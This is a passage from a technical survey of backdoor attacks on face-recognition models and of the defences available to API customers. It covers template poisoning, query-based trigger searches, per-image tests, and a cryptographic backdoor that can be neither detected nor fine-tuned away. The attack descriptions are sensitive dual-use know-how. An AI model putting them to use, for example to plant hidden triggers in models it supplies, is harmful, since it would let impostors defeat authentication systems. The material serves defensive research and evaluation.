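where w is a small weight. An attacker can exploit this by submitting a series of images, each close enough to the template for the system to accept it but a little nearer to his own face. In an invented example, the system accepts embeddings within a distance of 1, w is 0.1, and the attacker's face is 1.5 away from the template. An image at the edge of the accepted range moves the template by about 0.1. After about five of them, the attacker's own face is within range. The real user is now about 0.5 from the template and can still log in.

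Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic described an attack of this kind in *Biometric Backdoors* (2019). The detector they propose looks at the direction of successive updates. Ordinary changes in pose and lighting should push the template in varying directions, whereas the attacker's images keep pushing it towards his face. For two updates u₁ and u₂, the defender can measure this with

(u₁ · u₂) / (‖u₁‖ ‖u₂‖)

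which is close to 1 when both point the same way. A growing beard could also move the template steadily in one direction, so such a detector has to tolerate some consistent change or it will flag genuine users.

The detector needs the sequence of templates or the accepted embeddings, but not access to the weights. A customer who receives embeddings from an API and manages the templates could therefore run it. If the provider updates the templates internally, only the provider can run the detector, though the customer may be able to switch off automatic updates and re-enrol people periodically.

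### Comparing the embeddings of two models

*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for open-set systems that needs only embeddings. The defender sends each photograph to two extractors. If one has a backdoor and the photograph contains the trigger, that extractor should output an embedding close to the victim's, while the other's output should still match the person shown.

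The two embeddings are not directly comparable, because separately trained extractors arrange faces differently and may even produce vectors of different lengths. The defender therefore learns a translation from one extractor, called the probe, to the other, called the reference:

e′ = W · e_probe + c

She sends the same ordinary face photographs to both extractors and adjusts the matrix W and the vector c until e′ points in nearly the same direction as the reference embedding. The photographs need no names, and about 13,000 were enough. The training took seconds on a consumer graphics card. For every later photograph, she computes the cosine similarity between e′ and the reference embedding and treats a low score as a possible attack.

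The team trained FaceNet networks with and without backdoors and paired them with a ready-made extractor from the InsightFace project. They planted one-to-one backdoors with two digital triggers, a large checkerboard on the cheek and a small white square in the middle of the face. Backdoors with the small trigger were hard to plant, with an average success rate of only 39%. The team kept the networks that scored at least 80% on attack success and on three measures of ordinary accuracy, which left 23 with the large trigger and six with the small one.

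The detector's threshold determines how many ordinary photographs it wrongly flags. The table shows how many triggered images it missed at two settings.

| Reference and probe | Large trigger missed, 1% false alarms | Large trigger missed, 5% false alarms | Small trigger missed, 1% false alarms | Small trigger missed, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet, InsightFace | 36.6% | 1.9% | 33.2% | 4.9% |
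| InsightFace, backdoored FaceNet | 49.3% | 12.8% | 32.4% | 6.6% |
| Backdoored FaceNet, clean FaceNet | 0.6% | 0.0% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| Clean FaceNet, backdoored FaceNet | 1.5% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| Two backdoored FaceNets | 31.2% | 2.0% | 12.2% | 3.6% |

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the method caught more than 87% of triggered images in every pairing, but a building with 1,000 entries a day would stop about 50 legitimate people. At 1% it would stop about ten, but the detector missed 22% of triggered images on average. At 0.1% it often missed more than half. Like any detector that works during use, it cannot certify a network as clean, because, as Unnervik notes, it can only detect a backdoor when somebody activates it.

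Some of the misses may have been harmless. Unnervik and colleagues selected networks for how well the backdoor worked in classification, and in at least one of them the trigger moved the impostor's embedding away from the victim's. They expect stronger backdoors to be easier to detect, since they produce embeddings closer to the victim's, but they have not yet confirmed this. An unusual object can also make two clean extractors disagree. At the 5% setting, pairs of clean extractors flagged up to 31% of the images with the large checkerboard.

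Le Roux and colleagues think the method should also work against all-to-one backdoors, though they did not test this. They say the method needs at least one clean extractor, but the last row of the table suggests that it can work with two backdoored extractors if their backdoors differ. An attacker who planted the same backdoor in both could defeat the comparison, which is a reason to get them from unrelated suppliers. The method may not work against Li and colleagues' lamp, because neither extractor then has a backdoor and both might respond to the stripes in a similar way. A backdoored detector could cause the same problem by sending one distorted face to both extractors.

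An API that returns embeddings would be enough for one side of the pair, and the customer could run a free extractor on his own computer for the other. He would need to submit some 13,000 photographs to learn the translation, and repeat this if the provider changed its network. He also needs the intruder's photograph. A company that sends every door-camera image to the API has it, but an auditor who tests the service with his own photographs does not. A service that returns only similarity scores or match decisions does not supply the embedding that the translation needs.

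## Defences that need only queries

Several research teams have designed defences for a customer who can only send images and read the answers. In some, the customer queries the model many times to decide whether it has a backdoor. Others check each photograph before anyone acts on the model's answer.

Methods that test the model itself have succeeded mainly on digital triggers in closed-set networks that classify objects, digits or traffic signs, and their inventors did not test them on faces. Tests of individual photographs also do best on digital patches. When Wenger and colleagues tried one of these tests, STRIP, on photographs of people wearing real objects as triggers, it caught only 11% to 41% of them. For verification, the best result comes from pairing two models, which requires embeddings, and that experiment also used digital triggers.

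### Searching for a trigger without gradients

Neural Cleanse uses gradients to find a small pattern that makes the network classify every face as the same person. *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces B3D, which runs the same search using only queries. B3D needs an API that returns the probability of every identity.

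B3D minimises the same kind of total as Neural Cleanse, here called F, which is low when a small pattern makes the network identify many different people as the suspected target. The customer can't compute the gradient of F, but he can measure F for any pattern by stamping it on clean photographs and submitting them. The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a suspected target. Give every pixel i a probability qᵢ that the trigger covers it, and a provisional colour.
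2. Draw 50 random masks from these probabilities. Stamp each one on a small batch of clean photographs in the provisional colours, submit the results and compute F.
3. Estimate how F depends on the mask with (1/50) Σ 2 F(mⱼ) · (mⱼ − q), where the sum runs over the 50 masks.
4. Draw 50 random variations of the colours and estimate in a similar way how F depends on them.
5. Adjust the probabilities and colours slightly in the direction that lowers F, and go back to step 2.
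6. After a fixed number of rounds, start again with the next identity. At the end, check whether one identity has a much smaller mask than the others.

As an invented example of step 3, suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.5 and the customer draws only two masks. The first covers the pixel and gives F = 3, and the second leaves it uncovered and gives F = 5. The estimate for this pixel is ½ · (2 · 3 · 0.5 − 2 · 5 · 0.5) = −1. The negative sign means that covering the pixel lowers F, so step 5 raises its probability. In practice, two masks would be far too few because the other pixels also change at random. Averaging over 50 masks reduces this noise.

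On hundreds of clean and backdoored networks, B3D was at least as accurate as Neural Cleanse, which had access to the gradients. B3D classified 97.5% of the networks correctly on CIFAR-10, 100% on traffic signs and 96.0% on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. Neural Cleanse scored 95.0%, 100% and 96.0%.

Dong and colleagues also offer a version for customers who have no clean images. It starts from random images and uses queries to adjust them until the network assigns an equal number to each class. If the network assigned most of the images to one class, the search would find a tiny trigger for that class even without a backdoor. This version was almost as accurate as B3D, scoring 95.5% on ImageNet and matching B3D on the other datasets. It would be harder to use with a commercial face service. Amazon's Rekognition, for example, looks for a face before it computes anything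 else, so it might reject synthetic images that do not look like faces.

### DeBackdoor

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) is designed for a developer who has to check a model from an untrusted supplier before using it. The method also needs probabilities, but it evaluates each identity separately, without comparing mask sizes. It counts the network as backdoored if some trigger makes the network give the target's name for nearly every image.

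The attack success rate itself is a poor guide for the search, because it does not change until a trigger is good enough to change an answer. The team therefore replaces it with a smooth score. For a clean image x and the same image x′ with a candidate trigger, let d(x) be the probability of the target for x′ minus the highest probability of any other identity. The score is the average over all clean images of

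1 / (1 + exp(−λ · d(x)))

where λ controls how sharply the score changes when the target overtakes its rivals. Suppose that λ is 10, and that a change to the trigger raises the target's probability from 0.01 to 0.40 while its only rival falls from 0.99 to 0.60. The network still gives the wrong answer from the attacker's point of view, so the success rate stays at zero. The smooth score rises from about 0.0001 to 0.12, which tells the program to keep the change. (The paper recommends a λ of 0.6. With ordinary probabilities the score could then never exceed 0.65, so the team must have scaled something differently to reach the 99.9% it reports.)

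The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and changes it slightly at each step, for example by recolouring a pixel or moving the patch. It keeps every change that improves the score. Early on, it also keeps many changes that worsen it, so that it does not get stuck on a mediocre trigger, but it accepts fewer of these as the search goes on. The team used 10,000 steps and 32 clean images.

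The defender has to tell the program what kind of trigger to look for, such as a patch, a pattern blended over the whole image, a colour filter or a distortion. Popovic and colleagues compare this to antivirus software, which can miss a kind of attack nobody has described yet.

DeBackdoor tests its detector on 2,000 networks from a public competition and measures success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 1 in every test except for patches on handwritten digits, where it scored 0.9. Some of those patches were 10 × 10 pixels on 28 × 28 images, about 13% of the area. A patch that large can turn one digit into another even in a clean network. Every target the detector named wrongly was the digit 8, which is easy to produce by adding strokes to other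 digits.

Face recognition may have the same problem. A pair of glasses or a bandana can cover a similar share of the image, and the FIBA mask that Le Roux and colleagues tested makes even a clean extractor match different people. A search that allows such large patterns may find one that works on a clean network, but a search limited to small patterns may miss the glasses or bandana.

Customers also have no clear way to choose the threshold. Popovic and colleagues use 95%. For one attack that adds faint noise to the whole image, the triggers they found on CIFAR-10 scored an average of 75.0% in backdoored networks and 15.8% in clean ones. The two groups were perfectly separable, but a 95% threshold would have missed many of the backdoors. For a different attack, the average for clean networks was 48.1%. A customer with no other networks for comparison would not know whether a score of 60%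 was suspicious.

In the test closest to a physical trigger, the trigger was a natural feature of ordinary photographs. For instance, a network mislabelled pictures of rams only when the ram was in a green meadow. DeBackdoor found all of these backdoors without false alarms, while the best of six other methods, which had more access, found 62%. This is encouraging for detecting triggers such as glasses, but the networks had only 20 classes, none of them a person.

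### When the API returns only a name

Both searches need probabilities. If the API returns only a name, a small improvement in the trigger usually doesn't change the output. AEVA avoids this problem by testing inputs near the point where the returned name changes.

The customer takes a photograph of one person, x, and a photograph that the network assigns to the suspected target, x_t. He mixes them:

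(1 − α) · x + α · x_t

and tries different values of α until a slight change switches the answer to or from the target's name. From there, he adds 200 small random patterns uᵢ to the mixed image, one at a time, and records sᵢ = 1 when the answer is the target and sᵢ = −1 when it is anyone else. The average

(1/200) Σ sᵢ · uᵢ

points roughly in the direction that makes the target more likely. Away from this boundary, all 200 answers would be the same and the average would say nothing about the direction. A threshold that turns uncertain answers into "not sure" should not prevent this, because the method only needs to know whether the answer is the target.

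The customer uses such estimates to find a small change to the photograph that makes the network classify it as the target. In a clean network, the change tends to spread over many pixels. In a backdoored one, much of it is often concentrated where the trigger goes, producing a tall peak. The peak doesn't appear for every photograph. In the team's test, 47% of the peaks for a backdoored class were no higher than those for clean classes. If the results for different photographs are independent, a customer who takes the highest peak from six photographs has a 0.47⁶, or about 1%, chance of missing the backdoor. He repeats this for every class and looks for one with an unusually high total.

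*AEVA* reports tests on 240 backdoored and 240 clean networks for each of three datasets, which had 10, 100 and 200 classes. The method identified the correct target, and no other, in 91.7% to 96.7% of the backdoored networks, and correctly classified 95.4% to 99.2% of the clean ones as clean. Neural Cleanse, which had full access to the network, did about as well.

The triggers in these tests were small or faint. On images of 64 × 64 pixels, AEVA's accuracy fell to about 72% as the trigger approached 14 × 14 pixels, less than 5% of the image, and the method stopped working for larger ones. The paper argues that large triggers are impractical because people can see them. This is reasonable for a coloured square, but a pair of sunglasses is visible without looking suspicious. An attacker can also give one target several triggers, which spreads out the peak. With three triggers, accuracy was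 48.3%, but it rose to 88.3% when the team summed the five highest points instead of using only the highest.

### What a search costs for 1,283 people

AEVA normally uses 40 clean photographs per person, which comes to 51,320 for Chen and colleagues' 1,283 identities, but fewer may be enough. In a test with 200 classes, AEVA still found most backdoors with images from only eight of them. If eight people were also enough for face recognition, the customer would need 320 photographs, plus, for each suspected target, at least one image that the network already identifies as that person. If AEVA instead needed the same share of classes, 4%, the customer would have to photograph about 51 people, which would take 2,040 images.

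The number of queries is the bigger obstacle. The totals in the table are estimates based on the published settings, not results from the papers. The estimate for DeBackdoor assumes that the program stores the score of the current trigger instead of measuring it again at every step.

| Method | Answer needed | Clean images | Queries for 1,283 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | Probabilities | A clean set, or synthetic images | About 4.1 million per round, with batches of 32 images |
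| DeBackdoor | Probabilities | 32 | About 411 million |
| AEVA | A name | 51,320 | At least 13 billion |

The AEVA figure includes only one set of 200 queries per combination of photograph and target, but a real search would need several. At 100 queries a second, 411 million queries would take about 48 days and 13 billion would take more than four years. Popovic and colleagues needed about a minute per class for patches on their own graphics card, but an outside customer depends on the provider's rate limits and prices. At a tenth of a cent per query, DeBackdoor's 411 million queries would cost about $411,000.

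A customer could use fewer queries by checking only the people an attacker would most like to impersonate. If ten employees can enter the server room, DeBackdoor would need 3.2 million queries to check them, which would take about nine hours at the same speed. B3D and AEVA are less suited to a short list because they flag an identity that differs from the others, and ten may be too few for a reliable comparison.

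One-to-one backdoors make the search much larger. When an attack depends on the source identity, Popovic and colleagues run a separate search with clean images from each possible source. A network with 1,283 identities has about 1.6 million source-target pairs, so a complete search would take more than 500 billion queries.

None of the three methods applies directly to verification, which has no list of classes. A customer who receives similarity scores could search for a pattern that makes different people match, but he could not easily tell a backdoor from an ordinary weakness, and neither could a buyer with the weights.

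### Classifying a model by its answers

BProm, the method in *Prompting the Unseen*, tests how well a network can be adapted to an unrelated task by changing only the images and keeping the weights fixed. It does not search for a trigger. The customer puts a picture from the new task inside a frame of coloured noise and adjusts the noise until the network's answers match the new task's labels as often as possible. This technique, called visual prompting, can make a network trained on everyday objects recognise handwritten digits, for example.

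The method assumes that a backdoor makes the new task harder. For a trigger to make the network classify any image as the target, the network has to place the target class next to every other class, which distorts how it separates images. The team found that stronger poisoning reduced accuracy on the new task. For one attack on CIFAR-10, it fell from 53% to 40% when the poisoned share of training images rose from 5% to 20%.

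To decide how bad a result must be to count as suspicious, the defender trains about 20 small networks, half of them with a backdoor, using clean images from the suspect network's task. She finds a frame of noise for each network and records the probabilities it returns for a fixed set of framed pictures. She then trains a classifier on these probabilities to distinguish the networks with a backdoor from those without. She cannot compute the suspect network's gradients, so she finds its frame using only queries. She then submits the same pictures in that frame and uses the classifier to determine whether the network has a backdoor. Preparing 20 networks of one common design took the team 4.8 hours on a single graphics card.

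In tests on 30 clean and 30 backdoored networks, BProm had an AUROC of 1 for all eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.933 on traffic signs, even though its classifier was trained on only one kind of attack. The paper acknowledges that the method is much weaker on backdoors that send each class to a different wrong class.

Other results in the paper make these scores hard to interpret. In the main CIFAR-10 test, where the attacker poisoned 0.3% of the training images with a blended trigger, the AUROC was 1. In a separate test with 5% poison it was 0.607, although more poison should make detection easier. BProm also perfectly identified networks whose backdoor worked just 1.6% of the time. The classifier may have picked up another difference between the two groups of networks, perhaps in how they were trained. In the main table, each of eight rival methods also has exactly the same scores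 against two different attacks, on both datasets, which looks like a copying error.

Applying the method to faces would create further difficulties. The team used between 1% and 10% of the test images as clean data. Ten per cent of Chen and colleagues' test set is 1,283 photographs, or one per person on average, and a network can hardly learn to recognise someone from a single photograph. The method also needs a probability for every class, so it does not fit verification. A service that crops the image to the face before recognition would also remove the frame of noise, which is the only part of the image the customer can adjust.

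*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* is close to a query-only method, but it can't be run through an ordinary API because it feeds random inputs directly into the network's head, whereas an API accepts photographs and computes the features itself. To test a particular set of features, the customer would need a photograph that produces exactly those features, which he can't calculate without access to the earlier layers. An API that returned embeddings would not help, because he still couldn't submit features of his own. The provider could offer a separate way to query the head, but only for closed-set identification, because finished verification systems usually have no such head.

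### Testing each photograph

A company that sends every door-camera photograph to a recognition service can check each one for a trigger. STRIP does this by blending the photograph with clean photographs of other people and submitting the blends. Blends of an ordinary photograph should get varied and uncertain answers, because each shows two faces. A strong trigger should survive the blending and produce the target's name almost every time.

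STRIP measures the uncertainty of each answer with the entropy

H = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c

where p_c is the probability of person c, and averages it over the blends. If the network gives the target a probability of 0.97 and one other person 0.03, the entropy is about 0.19. If it divides the probability equally between four people, the entropy is 2. The company computes this average for photographs it trusts and picks a threshold below which, say, 5% of them fall. It then treats any new photograph below the threshold as a possible attack. With ten blends per photograph, a building with 1,000 entries a day would send 10,000 extra queries.

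STRIP needs probabilities, but a company that receives only names could use a rougher version and count how often the name stays the same.

On pictures of objects and signs, the results depend heavily on the trigger. Popovic and colleagues list the following detection rates, most of them taken from an earlier paper, at false alarm rates of 5% or less:

| Dataset | Patch that works on every class | Patch that works on one class | Colour filter that works on every class |
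|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Traffic signs | 97% | 10% | 34% |
| ImageNet-R, 20 classes | 44% | 10% | 14% |

STRIP probably fails in the second column because blending in an image from a different class hides the features that the backdoor needs in addition to the trigger. STRIP would have the same problem with a one-to-one backdoor in a face network, since the blended image no longer clearly shows the one person who can use the trigger.

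Wenger and colleagues' triggers worked on everybody, so this cannot explain the poor results with their volunteers. At a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, STRIP caught 11% to 41% of the photographs with a trigger, depending on the object. Flagging photographs at random would catch 5%. One possible reason is that blending makes the glasses or the bandana half-transparent, and a network trained on real objects may respond much less to a faint one. Sarkar and colleagues' results with filters and facial expressions were no better. All these experiments used closed-set networks with only ten people.

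Later tests replace blending with other changes. SCALE-UP, from 2023, multiplies all the pixel values by several whole numbers, which makes the image brighter and washes out its details. It then calculates

share of brightened copies that keep the original answer

and treats a high share as a sign of a trigger. This requires only labels and a few queries per photograph. The idea is that an ordinary object soon becomes unrecognisable, whereas a trigger often continues to produce the target.

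*Prompting the Unseen* compares SCALE-UP with other methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs of objects. For one network design, SCALE-UP's AUROC was 1.000 for a trigger that slightly warps the image, 0.742 for a patch and 0.515, close to chance, for a blended trigger made to escape detection. These results are weak evidence about how well it would detect glasses used as a trigger. Black frames stay black however much the image is brightened, while the skin around them turns white, so the backdoor may well survive. But a clean network might also keep giving the same name to an employee who always wears black glasses, and SCALE-UP would then repeatedly flag her by mistake.

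The same paper recommends checking the model before testing individual images. On a clean network, SCALE-UP's AUROC was about 0.5, and the paper concludes that such a test would reject many legitimate images. The AUROC doesn't show this. It shows only that the test could not tell images with a trigger from those without, and a trigger does no harm in a clean network. The number of legitimate people rejected depends on the threshold, which a company can set using its own clean photographs.

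A company could also use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, to check visitors' faces for unusual objects or patterns. This would require no access to the recognition system and would work equally well for verification. The model should be good at spotting a checkerboard on someone's cheek or a sticky note next to it. Reading glasses are much harder to flag as suspicious because they are ordinary, and a rule against glasses would stop everyone who wears them every day.

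### Removing the trigger before recognition

Purification alters every photograph to try to destroy any trigger without having to detect it. One method blurs the photograph and uses an image generator to restore the missing detail. A customer can do this on his own computer and submit only the result, so it adds no queries and doesn't require probabilities or a list of identities. He can treat enrolment photographs the same way.

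Purification can easily remove too much or too little from a face image. Fine details help distinguish one person from another, and a generator may restore them incorrectly. Sarkar and colleagues defeated one filter trigger by adding noise to incoming photographs, but the noise badly reduced clean accuracy. When the trigger is a real object, such as a pair of glasses, purification may remove too little. Many people in the generator's training images wear glasses, so it may faithfully restore the trigger.

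Li and colleagues tested a simpler kind of purification against their flickering lamp. They assumed that the defender already knew about the stripes and could process each photograph to remove them. The table shows the results for closed-set identification on PubFig, with simulated stripes, next to those for patching the network with Neural Cleanse.

| Trigger | Attack success without defence | After removing the stripes | After patching with Neural Cleanse |
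|---|---|---|---|
| Monochrome stripes | 76.6% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Coloured stripes | 88.6% | 79.8% | 79.0% |

For monochrome stripes, cleaning the photographs worked better than retraining the network, and a customer can do it without the weights. After cleaning, an intruder would still succeed about one time in four. Cleaning had little effect on the coloured stripes, even though the defender knew what to look for. An API customer who did not know about the lamp would have no reason to remove stripes.

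## What queries cannot establish

A customer's failure to find a trigger may not show that the service has no backdoor. Whether it does depends on how the customer chose the queries and how much control a possible attacker had over the model.

### Testing with random photographs

The simplest test requires no theory about the trigger. The customer submits ordinary photographs of people whose names he knows and looks for wrong answers. If a fraction p of such photographs contain the trigger, the chance that at least one of n photographs contains it is

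1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this chance to reach 95%, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which requires

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. If one photograph in a million contains the trigger, the customer needs about three million queries. If the trigger also works only one time in five, he needs about 15 million.

At 100 queries a second, three million queries take just over eight hours. Finding the photographs is harder, because each one has to be new. The customer must also recognise the backdoor among the system's ordinary mistakes. The clean network that Chen and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 97.83%, and at that rate it would fail on about 65,000 of the three million photographs. Only about three would contain the trigger. The customer could set aside the failures where the system answered "not sure", but in the rest it would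 give a wrong name, as it does when the trigger is present.

The fraction p depends on the customer's photographs, not on what an intruder will wear. If nobody in the photographs is wearing the right glasses, p is zero and no number of queries with them will reveal the backdoor. If the customer tests 12,830 photographs, as many as Chen and colleagues did, and the backdoor never responds, he can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 4,300 such photographs triggers it. That bound does not apply to an intruder who knows the trigger, because he will wear it every time.

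In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write more generally that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

A structured search, such as B3D or DeBackdoor, makes such assumptions and can therefore need far fewer queries than random testing. It builds its own test images and uses each answer to choose the next one. Suppose the trigger consists of 20 pixels in known places, each either black or white, which gives 2²⁰ possible patterns, or just over a million. If every correct pixel raises the target's probability a little, the customer can submit one pattern, change the pixels one at a time and find the trigger with 21 queries. If the probability doesn't rise until all 20 pixels are correct, the customer has to guess. The search therefore assumes that part of the trigger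 has part of the effect. It also assumes that the trigger has a form the program can produce, such as a small patch in a fixed place.

Backdoors that a network learns from poisoned images can respond gradually in this way. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues blended a cartoon cat into 115 training images at 2% opacity. The network identified 37.26% of test photographs as the target when the cat was blended in at 10% opacity, and 83.00% at 20%. But when Chen and colleagues used a pair of glasses as the trigger, other pairs never set off the backdoor, so a customer who sees only names and starts with the wrong object may get no hint that it resembles the trigger.

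### Comparing clean accuracy

Planting a backdoor might make a network slightly worse at recognising ordinary faces, which a customer can measure without knowing the trigger. After Chen and colleagues planted copies of a single photograph, clean accuracy ranged from 97.50% to 97.85% over ten runs, compared with 97.83% for the clean network. To judge whether 97.50% is unusually low, we need the sampling error. For an accuracy a measured on N independent images, the standard error is

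√( a(1 − a) / N ) = √( 0.9783 × 0.0217 / 12,830 ) ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percentage points. If a network's true accuracy were 97.83%, about 95% of such tests would give a result between 97.58% and 98.08%.

The lowest result falls just outside this range, but it is weak evidence of damage because it is the lowest of ten and the clean network's accuracy also has measurement error. If the two networks had been tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.18 points, and chance alone could explain a gap of 0.33. Using the same images for both makes the comparison more precise if the networks tend to make the same mistakes. But the test set has ten video frames of each person, and similar frames provide less information than independent photographs. Two clean networks trained from different random starting weights might also differ by a few tenths of a point, but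 Chen and colleagues give only one clean result, which is not enough to check this.

An API-only defender cannot tell whether poisoning has changed a network's accuracy, because he has no version trained on clean data to compare it with. If he measures 97.50%, he does not know whether the same network without poison would have scored 97.83% or 97.40%. The provider may advertise an accuracy measured on different photographs, but a change in lighting or camera could easily shift the score by more than a third of a point.

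Some backdoors do not lower accuracy. With 230 poisoned samples containing a random pattern at 20% opacity, clean accuracy was 97.90%, slightly above the clean network's. The attack succeeded 99.92% of the time when the pattern had 50% opacity. The cartoon attack that reduced accuracy to 95.59%, a drop of about 17 standard errors, would be obvious to somebody with a clean twin to compare it with. But the attacker could have avoided most of that drop by using half as many samples and the cartoon at 5% opacity instead of 2%. Accuracy was then 97.61%, within the range expected from sampling error, and the attack still succeeded 99.61% of the time.

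### A backdoor hidden behind a digital signature

An attacker who controls the whole model can plant a backdoor that causes no measurable loss of accuracy and produces no partial response to guide a search for it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this using digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the owner signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, no efficient program can produce a valid signature for a new message, even given many signed messages.

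The construction works with any classifier h:

1. The malicious trainer trains h in the normal way and generates a pair of keys.
2. She adds a program that reads each input as three parts: a message w, a field y for the desired answer, and a signature σ.
3. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the model returns the answer in y. Otherwise, it returns h's answer.
4. To use the backdoor, she writes the answer she wants into y, signs w and y with the secret key, and writes the signature into σ.

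The proof uses yes-or-no answers. With 1,283 people instead, y would need 11 bits to identify one of them. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing the last bit of a value shifts it by one level on a scale of 0 to 255. To store y and a 2,048-bit signature, the attacker would change at most 2,059 values, or 1.4%, and nobody would see the difference.

For every image without a valid signature, the backdoored model gives exactly the same answer as h. A tester who found an image on which they differ would therefore have forged a signature. If no efficient program can forge signatures, none can find such an image. Formally, let A be any tester that sends queries and then accepts or rejects the model, and let h′ be the backdoored model. The difference

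| Pr(A accepts h) − Pr(A accepts h′) |

shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c as the signature length n grows. The tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The same paper describes a simpler version that splits the input into n groups and checks one secret bit for each. A random input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so with n = 100 the 3/p rule gives about 4 × 10³⁰ queries. A structured search does no better, because the model responds the same way whether 99 bits are right or none. But anyone who collects enough triggered images can work out the secret bits, which is why the full construction uses signatures.

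The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, although nobody has proved it. A tester with unlimited computing power could forge a signature and find the backdoor.

Fine-tuning the model may not help either. On ordinary images, the signature check always fails, so in most natural versions its weights have zero gradient and training doesn't change them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also show how a trainer can protect any network from fine-tuning by combining three copies of it with a majority vote. A small change to any single weight can affect only one copy, so the vote stays the same and every gradient is zero.

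*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) later applied the idea to image classifiers. A decoder extracts a hidden message and signature from the image, and a switch replaces the network's output if the signature is valid.

### What the theorem does not cover

The insider in Chen and colleagues' badge system can only add images to the training set, so they cannot attach a signature checker to the model. A dishonest provider doesn't need one, because it runs the service and can return whatever name it likes. The theorem matters most when an honest provider buys its model from a dishonest trainer. The provider could test the model's answers as thoroughly as its customers do and still fail to find the backdoor.

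The attack also requires exact control over the digital input. An intruder at a door cannot choose the last bit of each pixel, because camera noise changes it. Someone who uploads a file through a banking app has more control, but compression, cropping or resizing would destroy the signature unless the model checked it before those steps. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor tolerate some changes to the input, so noise is not a complete defence.

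A glasses backdoor differs in both respects, because the network learns it from examples and it works across different faces and angles. The theorem therefore does not show that a poisoned glasses trigger is undetectable. Anyone who submits a photograph of a person in the right glasses may find the trigger, and a structured search may find something close to it. The paper suggests that data poisoning would probably fail its strictest test, in which the tester sees the whole model, because of methods such as Spectral Signatures. Wenger and colleagues' results make this less certain for triggers that are real objects, since Spectral Signatures found fewer than half of their poisoned images.

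The theorem rules out a query test that can certify any model as free of backdoors. A customer can still test for one kind of trigger, but a pass is little evidence that the trainer did not use another kind.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to keep it from affecting the answers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose that a program adds numbers modulo n, but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of its inputs. To add x and y, the user chooses a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so a majority vote over many values of u almost always gives the correct sum.

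The same approach can correct a backdoored model if the true answers follow a linear function. Let x* be the input that the attacker may have tampered with. The customer never submits it. He draws two other inputs, x and x′, on a straight line from x*, in such a way that each looks like a random input when taken by itself. A model that is accurate on average is probably right about both. If they lie at distances r and r′ from x*, he estimates the answer for x* as

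y* = ( r′ · f(x) − r · f(x′) ) / (r′ − r)

For example, if the distances are 4 and 6 and the model returns 11 and 15, the estimate is (66 − 60) / 2 = 3. Repeating this with other pairs and taking the median protects the estimate from a few corrupted answers. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the input.

However, small errors grow when the customer extends the line back to x*. The basic theorem allows for growth by a factor of 20 times the number of input values, or about three million for a face image with 150,528 values. To keep the final error below 0.1, the model's own errors would have to stay below about 0.00000003 on most inputs.

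Other versions cover polynomials and certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. For the yes-or-no functions, the customer queries the model to find which combinations of inputs matter, estimates their weights from his own labelled data and builds a new model.

These methods only need the vendor's service to answer queries, although it might reject the linear method's random inputs because they would not look like faces. The customer must know that the model is accurate on average, which he can check with random samples. He must also know that the true answers follow a suitable function, but nothing suggests that a person's identity is a linear or other simple function of pixel values. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for all data. If the labels follow no pattern, correcting a model takes about as many labelled samples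 and queries as learning from scratch takes samples.

Randomised smoothing, which averages the answers for several noisy copies of an image, is easier to apply to photographs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that the averaged answer barely changes when the trigger changes the image much less in total than the noise does. The customer has to know how large the trigger could be before choosing the noise.

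Noise strong enough to cancel a pair of glasses would probably hide the face as well. Suppose again that the glasses cover a tenth of the image and change those pixels by 100 levels. Measured as a distance between images, this equals random noise of about 32 levels on every pixel, and smoothing would need much stronger noise than that. Sarkar and colleagues' noise defence had the same problem. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers for every image close to the one she has chosen, and averaging those answers then doesn't help.

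### Asking more of the vendor

Casper and colleagues want vendors to give auditors more than query access. With white-box access, an auditor can compute gradients directly. They point out that many query-based attacks are inefficient ways of estimating the same gradients; B3D is one example.

With white-box access, the auditor can also search for suspicious changes in the network's activations instead of the image's pixels. Casper and colleagues expect this to make some failures, including backdoors, easier to find. The approach might suit glasses used as a trigger, since their pixels vary with the angle of the head. However, Casper and colleagues describe such methods as an active area of research and give no results for face recognition.

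"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" recommends "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the vendor's own test results. An auditor with the training data could count the images per identity, and if she also had the network, she could look for outliers among its activations. She could also read how the vendor collected its photographs and who could add files.

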